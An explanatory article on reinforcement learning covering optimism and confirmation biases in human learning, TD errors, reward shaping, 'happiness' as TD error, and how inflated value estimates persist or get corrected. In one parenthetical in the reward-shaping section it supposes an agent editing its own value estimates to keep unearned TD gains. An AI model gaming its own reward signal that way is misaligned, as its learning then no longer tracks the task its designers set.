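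Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, tested whether people simply favour good news. One group of 20 saw only the outcome of the option they chose, while another group also saw what the rejected option would have paid. People again learned more from good surprises about the option they chose, but they learned more from bad surprises about the one they rejected. In both cases they learned more from information that confirmed their choice, which Palminteri and colleagues called a confirmation bias.

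In principle, this bias can make a learner value two identical options differently. Suppose each option gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. For the chosen option, the learner uses a rate of 0.3 when the outcome is better than expected and 0.1 when it is worse, and it reverses these rates for the rejected option. If the learner sticks with one option, its estimate for that option settles around 0.75 and its estimate for the other around 0.25. The review *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* reports that fitted learning rates generally show this kind of asymmetry across tasks and species.

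*Children are full of optimism, but those rose-tinted glasses are fading* (Habicht, Bowler and colleagues, 2022) measured expectations more directly. The participants were 27 children aged 8 to 9, 38 adolescents aged 12 to 13, and 34 aged 16 to 17. They helped an astronaut reach planets by pressing buttons to charge a rocket. Before each of 40 trials, they said how many gold coins, from 1 to 7, they expected to find. They saw the number of coins even when they failed to reach the planet, so they could learn from every trial.

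All three age groups expected more coins than they found on average, and the youngest children overestimated the most. In the best-fitting model, every group learned faster from good surprises than from bad ones. The groups learned about equally fast from good surprises, but the youngest learned more slowly from bad ones. People with a larger gap between their two learning rates also had higher average expectations, with a correlation of 0.58. That correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Habicht and colleagues estimated the learning rates from the same stated expectations.

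The children's optimism also increased during the task. This is hard to explain if they started with high expectations that experience gradually lowered, but a learning rule that pushed their expectations above the true values could produce it. The task lasted only 40 trials and the rewards drifted throughout, so it couldn't show whether the inflation would have survived long exposure to stable odds. Habicht and colleagues also note that some other studies found the opposite of their result, with learning from bad surprises slowing with age.

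### What else could explain the choices

A person who learns equally from good and bad news can appear optimistic if the researcher's model starts from the wrong expectation. Suppose the person's initial estimate is 0.17, but the model's is 0.5. After a first win of 1, the person's surprise is 0.83, but the model calculates it as 0.5, so the fitted α₊ has to be higher to explain the resulting change in behaviour. After a first loss, the model overestimates the surprise, so the fitted α₋ has to be lower.

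Ni, Sun and Li (2023), in *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, found that the assumed starting estimate could change the conclusion. In their first experiment, 27 people chose between options with fixed odds. When the starting estimate was fixed at the midpoint between the two possible outcomes, the learning rates for good and bad surprises did not differ significantly. When a starting estimate was fitted for each person, the learning rate was higher for bad surprises. A second experiment with drifting odds gave the same result for gains, losses and a mixture of the two. If people do learn this way, the resting-point formula predicts estimates that are too low. With α₊ = 0.1 and α₋ = 0.3, an even chance of winning 1 gives a resting point of 0.25.

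But some of the fitted starting estimates are implausible. In the second experiment's gain condition, they averaged 0.009, although the options paid off between 25% and 75% of the time. These low estimates could reflect some other feature of people's behaviour, such as a tendency to stay with whichever option paid first, rather than an expectation of almost no reward. Ni and colleagues' models didn't represent that tendency separately.

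Optimism can also be a belief that people bring to a task and then revise. Stankevicius, Huys and colleagues (2014), in *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward*, gave 51 people a standard optimism questionnaire, then showed them unfamiliar patterns, each followed by a reward or no reward. After about four viewings of a pattern, participants chose between it and a square with a stated chance of reward. More optimistic people behaved as if the patterns were more likely to bring a reward. Questionnaire scores had a correlation of 0.44 with estimated prior beliefs but did not correlate with either learning rate.

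In a second experiment with different people, each pattern appeared about ten times, and the correlation fell to 0.01. This is expected if optimism is only a starting belief that evidence gradually outweighs. The second experiment also grouped each pattern's outcomes together instead of mixing them with others, which may have made them easier to remember. But Stankevicius and colleagues found a similar difference within the first experiment, where optimists and pessimists differed on patterns seen fewer than four times but not significantly on those seen more often.

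These results don't rule out a confirmation bias, because people watched the outcomes without choosing them, so they had no earlier choice to confirm. The results show that a questionnaire measure of optimism can predict inflated expectations without predicting expectations that stay inflated.

A habit of repeating choices could also explain the positive bias. If someone loses and then picks the same option again, a model without habits can fit this only by giving the loss little effect on the person's estimate. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* reanalysed the 2017 data from Palminteri and colleagues. For the group who saw only their chosen option's outcome, a model without habits reproduced the bias (p = 0.03). The bias was no longer significant when the model included a tendency to repeat the last choice (p = 0.19), and it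 almost disappeared when that tendency could build up over several choices (p = 0.88).

With only 20 people, a non-significant result doesn't prove that the bias is zero. The two explanations are also hard to separate because a person who discounts losses will repeat choices more often, and a habit term can account for part of that effect. Palminteri's 2023 reanalysis of several experiments found that adding a gradual habit term to the model made the confirmation bias smaller but didn't eliminate it overall.

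Other experiments show why models need to account for such habits. In *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted separate habit and reward-learning processes to the choices of ten mice. Habit influenced choices more than three times as much as reward learning did. Suppressing part of the motor cortex while the mice were choosing reduced repetition, whereas suppressing another frontal area after rewards impaired learning. Strong repetition therefore doesn't require an inflated value estimate. People can also have the opposite habit. In the human task that Colas, O'Doherty and Grafton (2024) analysed in *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis*, more people tended to alternate between actions than to repeat them.

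Even a good fit would not establish that people use two learning rates. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) used a language model to search for programs that predict human choices. The programs it found fitted data from 386 people on a learning task better than the standard model with two rates did.

Of these explanations, only unequal learning rates would keep a person's estimates too high indefinitely. A high starting belief fades with evidence, and a habit of repeating choices involves no inflated estimate. Choices alone rarely show which explanation is right. The stated expectations in the children's study are better evidence for unequal rates, because a habit of repeating choices can't easily explain them, but they come from one short task.

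### When an optimistic rule improves choices

An inaccurate estimate can still help an agent choose well, because the choice depends on the difference between the options' estimates. Cazé and van der Meer showed in 2013 that learning more from good surprises can help when rewards are rare. In the table above, options that pay 10% and 20% of the time have resting points of 0.25 and 0.43. The gap grows from 0.10 to 0.18, so a learner that usually, but not always, picks the higher estimate will make fewer mistakes. The same learning rates hurt when rewards are common, because options that pay 80% and 90% of the time have resting points of 0.92 and 0.96, which shrinks the gap from 0.10 to 0.04.

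Homma and Takezawa (2024), in *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, let both learning rates evolve in simulated populations of 1,000 agents. Each agent faced four tasks in which it chose between a more variable and a less variable option. Evolution on average favoured a higher α₊ than α₋ if the more variable option paid better in at least one task, but not if the less variable option always paid better. The result held when agents could also evolve a tendency to repeat choices. Selection can therefore favour an optimistic rule, though the simulation can't show that human learning evolved this way.

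Confirmation bias can also help, by making a good choice less sensitive to noise. Suppose one option gives a reward 60% of the time and the other 40%, and the learner sees both outcomes. With the same rates of 0.3 and 0.1, reversed for the rejected option, a learner that sticks with the better option comes to estimate the two at about 0.82 and 0.18. A few bad outcomes are then unlikely to make it switch. But if it sticks with the worse option, that option's estimate settles around 0.67 and the better one's around 0.33, so the learner keeps preferring the wrong option even though it sees both outcomes.

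This can also happen after a change in the odds. *Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence* describes simulations in which confirmation bias is more useful when the odds stay the same than when they change. If the 60% and 40% options swap places, the old favourite's estimate falls from 0.82 toward 0.67, while the other's rises from 0.18 toward only 0.33. Both estimates move in the right direction, but not far enough to change the learner's choice.

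## Can an agent reward itself by raising its own expectations?

The optimistic rules in the last section inflate estimates as a side effect of learning. In an actor-critic agent, inflated estimates might also work as a reward, because the actor learns from the TD error rather than from reward alone. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, Rojas and Lee (2026) give the rule for A2C, a common actor-critic design. Under this rule, the TD error determines how much more or less likely the actor becomes to repeat an action.

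A step that earns no reward can therefore count as a success if it leads to a state with a high estimated value. Suppose the critic's estimates for the corridor are correct except in the second room, where the estimate is 10.9 instead of 0.9. Walking from the first room into the second brings no reward, but the TD error is 0.9 × 10.9 − 0.81 = 9, which is nine times the only reward in the corridor.

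### The gain is paid back on leaving

When the agent moves on to the third room, the TD error is 0.9 × 1 − 10.9 = −10. At the door, it is 1 − 1 = 0. The loss of 10 comes one step after the gain of 9, so discounting reduces the loss to 9 and the two cancel.

The same cancellation happens in any episode (one complete run, such as a walk through the corridor), as long as the critic's estimates stay fixed while it lasts. Let the agent visit states s₀, s₁, ..., s_T and receive reward r_t on leaving s_t. Multiply each TD error by γᵗ and add them up:

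Σ γᵗδ_t = Σ γᵗr_t + [γV(s₁) − V(s₀)] + [γ²V(s₂) − γV(s₁)] + ... + [γᵀV(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹V(s_{T−1})]

Every estimate between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Removing them leaves

Σ γᵗδ_t = Σ γᵗr_t + γᵀV(s_T) − V(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum. If the episode ends at the door, V(s_T) is 0, and the total is the return minus the starting estimate. In the corridor it is 0.81 − 0.81 = 0, and it would still be 0 if the second room's estimate were a million. Raising the first room's estimate, V(s₀), lowers the total by the same amount.

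Learning makes the agent worse off. With α = 0.5, the walk just described raises the first room's estimate from 0.81 to 5.31 and lowers the second room's from 10.9 to 5.9. The discounted TD errors on the next walk add up to 0.81 − 5.31 = −4.5, because the jump of 9 raised the first room's estimate above the discounted reward at the door.

Storing values in a table also limits the net good surprise an agent can get from a state. Each update changes the state's entry by α times the TD error, so with a constant α, all the TD errors the agent receives on leaving that state add up to the entry's net change divided by α. If the entry can rise only from 0 to 10 and α is 0.5, that total cannot exceed 20. The agent could keep getting good surprises forever, with no bad ones to offset them, only if its estimate never stopped rising.

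All this depends on training the actor on changes in the estimate. An agent rewarded with the estimate itself could stay in the second room and receive 10.9 at every step. *Perceptual Values from Observation* (2019), which describes training agents on a value function learned from observation, warns that maximising such a function directly can trap an agent in places where the function is wrong, so it also introduces a reward equal to the discounted change, γV(s′) − V(s).

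### The same sum in reward shaping

Researchers who design rewards encountered this problem earlier. They often add rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, because an agent may take very long to reach a distant goal by chance. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained to ride a bicycle in 1998. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

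Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules this out. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

"Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that adding a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′ leaves the set of best policies unchanged, where Φ is a function of the state and γ is the discount factor. Any other extra reward for moving between states can change the best policy in some environments. The proof subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for the best possible returns, which gives the Bellman equation for the task with the extra reward. Each state's true value falls by Φ(s) whichever action the agent takes there, so the ranking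 of the actions stays the same.

The TD error is the reward plus a shaping reward whose potential is the critic's own value estimate. An actor that learns from the whole discounted sum of TD errors therefore has the same best policy as one that learns from the reward alone, however inflated the estimates are.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that every step around a loop can give a positive shaping reward, so the theorem is overstated when people summarise it, as they sometimes do, as saying that a loop earns no shaping reward. Suppose the potential Φ is −10 in every room and 0 outside, and γ is 0.9. Each step between rooms then gives a reward of −9 + 10 = 1. An agent that circles forever collects a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. An agent standing at the door collects the same total in one step by leaving, so circling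 gains nothing overall.

The guarantee requires the potential to depend only on the state. If the task can go on forever with γ below 1, the potential must also be bounded. If γ is 1, every policy must eventually reach an end state, where the potential must be 0. The original theorem also assumes that the potential never changes, whereas a critic's estimates change throughout training. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to changing potentials in 2012.

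With changing estimates, the cancellation works only if the agent loses on departure the same number it gained on arrival. Suppose the second room's estimate is 10.9 when the agent enters, but other experience corrects it to 0.9 before the agent leaves. The TD errors are then 9 and 0, and the actor keeps the 9. Implementations of PPO normally avoid this by computing all the TD errors in a batch with one fixed version of the critic. (An agent able to edit its own estimates could create such a gap on purpose, but ordinary learners have no means of doing so.)

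*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that giving a Q-learner shaping rewards from a fixed potential Φ produces the same updates as adding Φ to its initial estimates. Suppose two Q-learners, Ann and Bob, have the same learning rate and the same experiences. Ann's estimates start at Q₀(s, a) and she receives the shaping reward as well as the ordinary reward, while Bob's start at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and he receives only the ordinary reward. On the first update, both TD errors include γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), Ann's because of the shaping reward and Bob's because of his higher starting estimates. Both therefore change their entries equally, and the same argument applies to every later update, so Bob's estimates always exceed Ann's by exactly Φ(s).

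Ann and Bob also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between the estimates within a state. Always taking the action with the highest estimate meets this condition, as do the usual ways of adding randomness. The proof assumes the estimates are stored in a table, and the equivalence fails if the potential changes over time. When the equivalence holds, rewarding an agent according to a fixed set of raised expectations is the same as starting it with those expectations, and an agent that learns with a table and keeps visiting every state eventually loses its starting errors.

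### When an episode stops too early

The leftover term γᵀV(s_T) is 0 only if the final estimate is 0. If a time limit stops the walk just as the agent enters the second room, the agent gets the 9 and no later negative error cancels it. The formula gives the same result, 0 + 0.9 × 10.9 − 0.81 = 9, where the first 0 is the reward.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which shaping changes the best policy. An agent can finish in either of two places. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, finishing at the first is worth 100 + 10γ and finishing at the second is worth 1,000γ. The agent therefore prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which includes nearly every discount factor in use.

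Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends, even if the same state has another potential when the agent only passes through it. This restores the balance, but doing the same with a critic's estimates can penalize good actions. If a time limit ends the episode in the second room while the agent is heading for the door, a final estimate of 0 treats the state as if no reward would have followed, and the last step gets a TD error of −0.81. Designers who use time limits only to save computing time therefore often keep the final estimate, and any inflation in it then affects the actor's updates.

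When γ is below 1, a longer episode reduces how much the leftover potential adds to the return measured from the start. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) studies navigation with a limit of 324 steps, which multiplies the final potential by γ³²⁴. With γ = 0.99, that factor is about 0.04, so an excess of 10 adds about 0.4 to the total for the episode. With γ = 1, the usual choice in training language models, the full 10 is added however long the episode is. Even with discounting, most of the distortion remains for actions near the limit. With γ = 0.99, an excess of 10 still counts as 9.8 two steps before the limit.

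### Why a short-sighted actor may linger

In the simplest version of A2C, the actor learns from one TD error at a time, so the sum for each action stops after one step. Suppose the agent is in the second room and can either stay for a step or go on to the third. Staying brings no reward and only delays the exit. The table compares staying once before leaving with leaving immediately.

| Estimate for the second room | What the actor learns from | Stay once | Leave now |
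|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (correct) | One TD error | −0.09 | 0 |
| 10.9 | One TD error | −1.09 | −10 |
| 10.9 | TD errors weighted with λ = 0.95 | −9.64 | −10 |
| 10.9 | Full discounted sum | −10.09 | −10 |

With correct estimates, leaving is better by 0.09. The inflation lowers the TD error by 1 for staying and by 10 for leaving, so a one-step actor now ranks staying far above leaving. Both TD errors are negative, so each action becomes less likely when the agent tries it. But the agent must choose one of the two, and the update against leaving is about nine times as strong, so on balance the agent stays more often.

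The full sum restores the correct ranking, including the true difference of 0.09, because an agent that stays still takes the loss when it finally leaves. At the usual compromise of λ = 0.95, staying once still looks better by 0.36. Leaving looks better only when λ is above 0.99.

The attraction lasts until the second room's estimate falls below 1, which takes seven departures or 47 steps of waiting with α = 0.5. Waiting makes the inflation last longer, but not durably when the estimates are stored in a table, because waiting also lowers the estimate.

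The actor's habit may outlast the error that caused it. By the time the critic is accurate, the agent may almost never leave the room. The true value of a room the agent never leaves is 0, and the estimate falls toward that. The estimate is then no longer inflated, but the agent still isn't getting the reward at the door. It recovers only if it occasionally tries leaving, which now produces a positive TD error.

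Estimates that are too low have the opposite effect and make an early exit attractive. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives an example from a grid with lava, where the potential is negative far from the goal and rises toward 0 near it. At half the maximum distance, a step forward earns a shaping reward of at most 0.12, while a step into the lava earns 0.5 because it ends the episode and resets the potential to 0. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same amount whether the agent reaches the goal or dies, so only the task's own reward differs between the two outcomes. An actor that gave most weight to the next step could still learn to prefer the lava.

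### Two readings of the TD error

The limit on lifetime surprise assumed that each TD error changes the corresponding estimate by exactly α times the error. Rojas and Lee show that this assumption can fail when values are not stored in a table. They call the usual TD error explicit, and define the implicit TD error as the change in the estimate after an update, divided by α. The two are always equal in a table.

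The explicit and implicit errors differ even for the corridor learner with a single weight. It multiplies the weight by 0.9 to get the second room's estimate. An explicit error of 1 in that room changes the weight by 0.9α, which changes the estimate by 0.81α. Dividing by α gives an implicit error of 0.81. If the multiplier were 2, the implicit error would be 4. Neural networks have no such simple formula, and updating on many samples at once adds further differences because each sample also changes the estimates for the others.

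The telescoping sum still holds when estimates share weights, because it uses explicit errors and applies to any fixed set of estimates, however they are computed. The lifetime limit no longer holds, though. Suppose two rooms share one weight as their estimate, one exit gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the agent visits both rooms equally often. The weight settles around 0.5. For as long as the agent keeps this routine, each visit to the rewarded room gives a good surprise of 0.5 on average, and each visit to the unrewarded room gives a bad surprise of the same size. The unrewarded room's estimate therefore stays inflated by 0.5. But the good surprises come from the room whose estimate is too low, so the agent still gains nothing by inflating an estimate.

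Rojas and Lee measured the gap between the two errors in networks of different sizes. On the Atari game Breakout, the gap was larger for a network with 6.7 million parameters than for one with 0.4 million, and it narrowed as learning settled. They then trained A2C actors on each kind of error in the simulated running task HalfCheetah. Implicit errors gave slightly higher scores over eight runs, which is weak evidence that the choice of error matters for actors.

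The effect was much larger for the running estimate of average reward that some agents keep and update with their own TD errors. In Breakout, explicit errors could make this estimate diverge, while implicit errors kept it more stable. Rojas and Lee attribute this partly to the gap between the two errors, which enters the estimate at every update and can build up. So an estimate that an agent updates with its own TD errors can drift away from the rewards it receives, although here the drift came from instability and didn't benefit the agent.

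### If happiness is the TD error

An agent might value good surprises for their own sake. In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) propose defining an agent's happiness at a step as its TD error, setting aside whether the agent feels anything. They treat reward as corresponding to pleasure, and happiness as how much better things turned out than the agent expected. A passenger who gets a free drink just as the plane's engines fail receives a reward, but she is unhappy because the fall in her expectations outweighs it.

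"A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents" defines happiness as TD error and proves that an agent with correct estimates has an expected happiness of zero. Good luck and bad luck cancel on average, and the agent can otherwise gain happiness only by expecting too little. Durably inflated estimates make it less happy. The optimistic learner from the last section, for example, settles on an estimate of 0.75 for an even chance of winning 1. Its TD error is 0.25 after a win and −0.75 after a loss, which averages −0.25. By this definition, it stays slightly unhappy for as long as it stays too optimistic.

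Low expectations don't guarantee happiness either. Daswani and Leike describe an agent that can stay where it is for no reward, or take a reward of -1 to reach a place that gives 2 at every step. If the agent expects slightly less than nothing from moving, it never moves, and its happiness is always zero. If it expects slightly more than nothing, it moves, has one bad step, and then gets good surprises until its estimates catch up. Both agents start with estimates near zero, so by the telescoping sum, the discounted total of their happiness is close to their return. The second agent is happier because it found more reward. Its optimism slightly reduced that total and helped only by changing what it did.

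Daswani and Leike compared their definition of happiness with data from a phone game in which 18,420 people chose between sure rewards and gambles and repeatedly rated their happiness. The average correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.56. A model that equated happiness with accumulated reward did about as well, at 0.59. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, which made reward and surprise hard to tell apart.

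### Choosing goals for the surprise they will bring

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, goes further and proposes that agents choose both their actions and their goals to maximise expected prediction error, meaning the expected discounted sum of future TD errors. The aim is to explain how people invent new goals, such as visiting a record number of pubs, without anyone rewarding them from outside. The agent gives itself a reward of 1 for reaching whatever goal it has chosen. With the estimates held fixed, the telescoping sum turns the quantity to maximise into

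U(s) = V^π(s) − V(s)

This reverses the sign of the inflation. Once the agent has chosen a goal, V(s) is constant, so the agent does best by pursuing that goal efficiently. When comparing goals, it prefers those where it can do much better than its estimate. Goals it has already mastered produce no surprise, and impossible goals produce either no surprise or disappointment.

An agent of this kind gains nothing by inflating its own value estimates, because every unit added to V(s) removes a unit from U(s). Gershman also considers an agent that values a mixture of ordinary return and prediction error. Inflation lowers that mixture too, unless prediction error has no weight. However, an agent that could forget a skill, or lower its estimate of its own chances, could increase its expected surprise without performing any better. Gershman rules this out by assuming that estimates stay fixed, or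 change only slowly, while the agent computes its TD errors.

Gershman also uses the proposal to explain why people avoid unwelcome information. For example, people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. He writes that optimistic estimates make the expected prediction error positive, so agents avoid information that might close the gap. But his formula gives the opposite sign, since U(s) is negative when V(s) is too high. He also suggests that agents postpone bad surprises because discounting makes later ones count less, which fits the formula better. But postponement doesn't help an agent that counts the whole sum. If it waits in a room inflated by 10, it loses 1 per step, and those losses add up to the same 10 it would lose by leaving. Information that improves later choices would raise U(s). Postponement helps only an agent that looks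 only a few steps ahead, like the lingering actor, so information avoidance is better evidence for short-sightedness than for Gershman's full proposal.

An agent could still deceive itself when it forecasts surprise. It never observes V^π(s), so it has to predict how well it will do at each goal. If it uses V(s) as that prediction, every goal has an expected surprise of zero and the agent has no basis for choosing. It needs a separate forecast that can differ from V(s), and that forecast can be too high. An agent that compares many goals this way tends to pick one it has overrated, as Q-learning does with actions. Gershman doesn't specify how the agent should make these forecasts, and he acknowledges that the proposal isn't yet a practical algorithm. If the agent learned them from the TD errors it received, it would lower an inflated forecast after pursuing the goal and being disappointed.

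## Does acting on an inflated estimate expose it?

An agent that prefers whatever it rates most highly will keep trying the options it overrates. If it can compare each result directly with its estimate, each disappointing result removes part of the inflation. This works well for an agent with a few separate options. It is much less reliable when the agent learns from its own estimates of later states and computes all its estimates from shared parameters, because the estimate that turns out to be too high may not be the one that caused the error.

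### Trying what it overrates

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a slot machine. Arm A always gives a reward of 1, but the agent estimates its value at 5. Arm B always gives a reward of 2, which the agent estimates correctly. Each pull is a complete episode, so the target is the reward alone. The agent is greedy, meaning it always pulls the arm with the higher estimate, and its learning rate is 0.1.

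The first pull of A produces a TD error of 1 − 5 = −4, which lowers A's estimate to 4.6. After n pulls, the estimate is 1 + 4 × 0.9ⁿ. After 13 pulls it is 2.02, just above B's estimate of 2. The 14th pull lowers it to 1.92, and the agent switches to B. Because B pays 2, its estimate stays at 2 and the agent never returns to A.

The agent leaves A before the correction finishes, so A's estimate stays 0.92 too high as long as the agent stays greedy. This inflation is durable, but it can't affect the agent's choice. When each arm has its own entry, an arm the agent has stopped choosing can stay overrated only if its estimate is below that of the arm the agent prefers.

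Optimistic initial values, a method that starts every estimate too high, uses this kind of disappointment to make a greedy agent explore. If both arms start at 5, pulling either one lowers its estimate, so the agent switches between them. It pulls A for the 14th and last time after 50 pulls of B, and then stays with B. If both arms start at 0 and the agent happens to try A first, A's estimate rises to 0.1 and the agent pulls A forever, never discovering that B gives twice the reward. In Sutton and Barto's test with ten arms, a greedy agent with optimistic initial values received less reward at first than one that chose randomly 10% of the time, but more later on. The method produces exploration only at the start, so it doesn't help if the rewards change after the inflated estimates have come down.

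Underrated options don't get the same correction, because a greedy agent has no reason to try them. Denrell and March, who study learning in organisations, called this the hot stove effect in 2001. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat who sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

The effect can make a learner abandon a good option even if it starts with the right estimate. Suppose one arm always pays 0 and another pays 1.2 or −1 with equal probability, so the second arm's true value is 0.1. An agent with α = 0.1 starts with both values right and pulls the second arm. If the first pull is a loss, the arm's estimate falls to −0.01, below the first arm's 0, and the agent never pulls it again. Half of all such agents stop after that first pull. The rest stop later, because a run of eight losses eventually happens and is enough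 to push any estimate they can reach below 0.

Under greedy choice, the lasting errors that affect behaviour are therefore mostly pessimistic. An agent that occasionally picks an arm at random will correct both optimistic and pessimistic errors, since it never stops sampling either arm.

### When the target is another estimate

Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call this process corrective feedback, in which acting on a wrong estimate produces the data that corrects it. They argue that bootstrapping can weaken or remove this feedback. In the slot-machine example, the estimate was compared with a reward after each pull. If the target is instead another estimate that is too high, visiting the state more often only moves the first estimate closer to that wrong value.

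If the agent stores its value estimates in a table, updates will still eventually correct an inflated estimate as long as the agent keeps visiting every entry. If the estimates share parameters, how often the agent updates each state also matters, because frequent updates to one state can undo rare corrections to another.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of seven states. The agent starts at the root and goes left or right twice to reach one of four leaves, where it receives a reward and the episode ends. The states fall into two groups, and updating one state also changes the estimates for the others in its group. The agent passes through the root in every episode but reaches any particular leaf much less often. Most updates therefore fit the upper states to leaf estimates that are still wrong, and these updates can also disturb leaf estimates that were already right. Training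 on the leaves first and working upward avoids most of these problems, and the estimates settle within a few rounds.

They also tested the idea on a 16 × 16 grid, using a small neural network. They gave the learner every possible transition (a state, an action, the reward and the next state), and the agent's behaviour only determined how much weight each one received. When the targets were the true values, error fell fastest in the states the agent visited most, until learning was nearly complete by about round 25. With bootstrapped targets, error often grew in those states for long periods.

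To track this, they defined value error as the average size of the gap between the learner's estimate and the best achievable value, weighted by how often the current policy takes each action in each state:

E = average of |Q(s, a) − Q*(s, a)|

Here Q* is the best achievable value, and the vertical bars remove the sign, so an estimate that is too high by 1 counts the same as one that is too low by 1. A value error that stays high shows that the estimates have not been corrected, but not that they are inflated.

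When the learner trained only on its latest behaviour, value error fell quickly and then levelled off well above zero, although the network could represent the right values. When it trained on a replay buffer (a store of past experience), it sometimes came close to the best possible return and then got worse as value error jumped. In a grid with sparse rewards, value error was unstable and the return stayed low. A lack of exploration can't explain these failures, because the learner already had every transition, including the rewarded ones.

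Kumar and colleagues also give a theorem about a tree with H levels, in which one action at one leaf gives a reward of 1 and every other action gives 0. They state that Q-learning with shared features may need on the order of γ^(−H) updates, even though the features can represent the right values almost perfectly. With γ = 0.99, this factor is about 2.7 for 100 levels and about 23,000 for 1,000 levels. The argument starts with estimates near 0, so the lasting error is an underestimate of the rewarded path.

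The printed proof assumes that if the rewarded action has a small weight in the training data, one round of fitting can move the estimates only slightly. This is false when the estimates are stored in a table, because an exact fit copies the reward into the right entry in the first round, however small the weight. Nothing in the proof seems to exclude this case. The result may still hold for features that force many states to share parameters, but the grid experiments are better evidence than the proof.

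Their remedy, also named DisCor, trains a second network to predict how wrong each estimate is. The learner then gives less weight to transitions whose targets depend on unreliable estimates. If Δ is the predicted error of the next estimate, the weight is proportional to exp(−γΔ/τ), where τ is a setting that starts at 10. A transition that ends an episode has a relative weight of 1, because its target contains no estimate. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 10, a transition with Δ = 10 has a relative weight of about 0.41. Correction therefore tends to start at the rewards and spread backward, as in the tree. However, the second network also learns by bootstrapping, so its predictions can be wrong.

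On the grids, value error generally fell steadily with DisCor. On MT10, a set of ten robotic tasks that one agent must learn together, DisCor's success rate was 50% higher than that of SAC, the actor–critic method it modified. After 500,000 steps, DisCor had made progress on seven tasks and SAC on three. On standard simulated movement tasks, which SAC already handled well, the two performed about equally. A common alternative, giving more weight to transitions with large TD errors, did poorly on the robotic tasks. A large TD error may mean that the target is wrong, and extra training on a wrong target spreads the mistake.

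### Leakage between similar states

Inflation can also last when the agent keeps visiting the overrated states and trains on exactly what happens there. Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, studied an agent that wandered at random through spaces divided by walls. In one layout, a wall completely separated two rooms and only the lower room contained a reward, so the true value of every point in the upper room was 0.

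The network received only the agent's coordinates, so points just across the wall from each other gave it almost the same input. It trained on 100 walks of up to 2,000 steps each, with γ = 0.99. When it learned from full returns, it made errors close to the wall but was otherwise fairly accurate. With TD learning, it overestimated values in the upper room even well away from the wall, and seemed to underestimate values in the lower room. Penedones and colleagues call this leakage propagation. The network first gives similar values to points on opposite sides of the wall, and bootstrapping then spreads the error through the rest of the room.

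They also worked out how far the error spreads in a simple case. Number the states 0, 1, 2 and so on, moving away from the wall. At each step the agent moves one state farther away with probability p, or one state closer with probability q = 1 − p, where p is less than one half. No state gives a reward, so every true value is 0. Suppose the network's confusion holds the estimate next to the wall, V(0), at some positive number c. The other estimates stop changing on average when

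V(s) = γ[pV(s + 1) + qV(s − 1)]

The only solution that doesn't grow without limit is

V(s) = c × kˢ, where k = [1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)] / (2pγ)

The inflation is therefore multiplied by k with each step away from the wall. Suppose c = 10 and p = 0.4. With γ = 0.9, k is about 0.73, and the estimate ten steps from the wall is about 0.45. With γ = 0.99, k is about 0.96, and the same estimate is about 6.4. As γ approaches 1, the estimates throughout the room approach 10.

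The agent can walk through these states forever without correcting their value estimates, because the average TD error is zero everywhere except next to the wall. The earlier proof that errors can't sustain themselves doesn't apply, because something outside the TD rule, the network's tendency to give nearby coordinates similar values, keeps one of the estimates inflated.

This inflation lasts, but it is bounded. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that when an agent learns from its own behaviour and its estimates are weighted sums of fixed features, TD learning's final error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error those features allow. With γ = 0.99, that factor is about 7.

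Changing the inputs so that the two sides of a wall looked different removed most of the leakage. Penedones and colleagues first did this by hand, using their knowledge of the map. They then trained networks to learn such inputs from the walks alone, for example by predicting the number of steps between two points. The learned inputs also reduced the error, but by less.

Training on full returns, as several recent language-model critics do, prevents this spread but not the original confusion between similar states.

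### Values that no single policy can earn

Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will take the highest-rated action in every future state. When those estimates share parameters, there may be no single parameter setting that would lead the agent to make all of those choices, but the learner combines their values anyway. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) calls the resulting error delusional bias.

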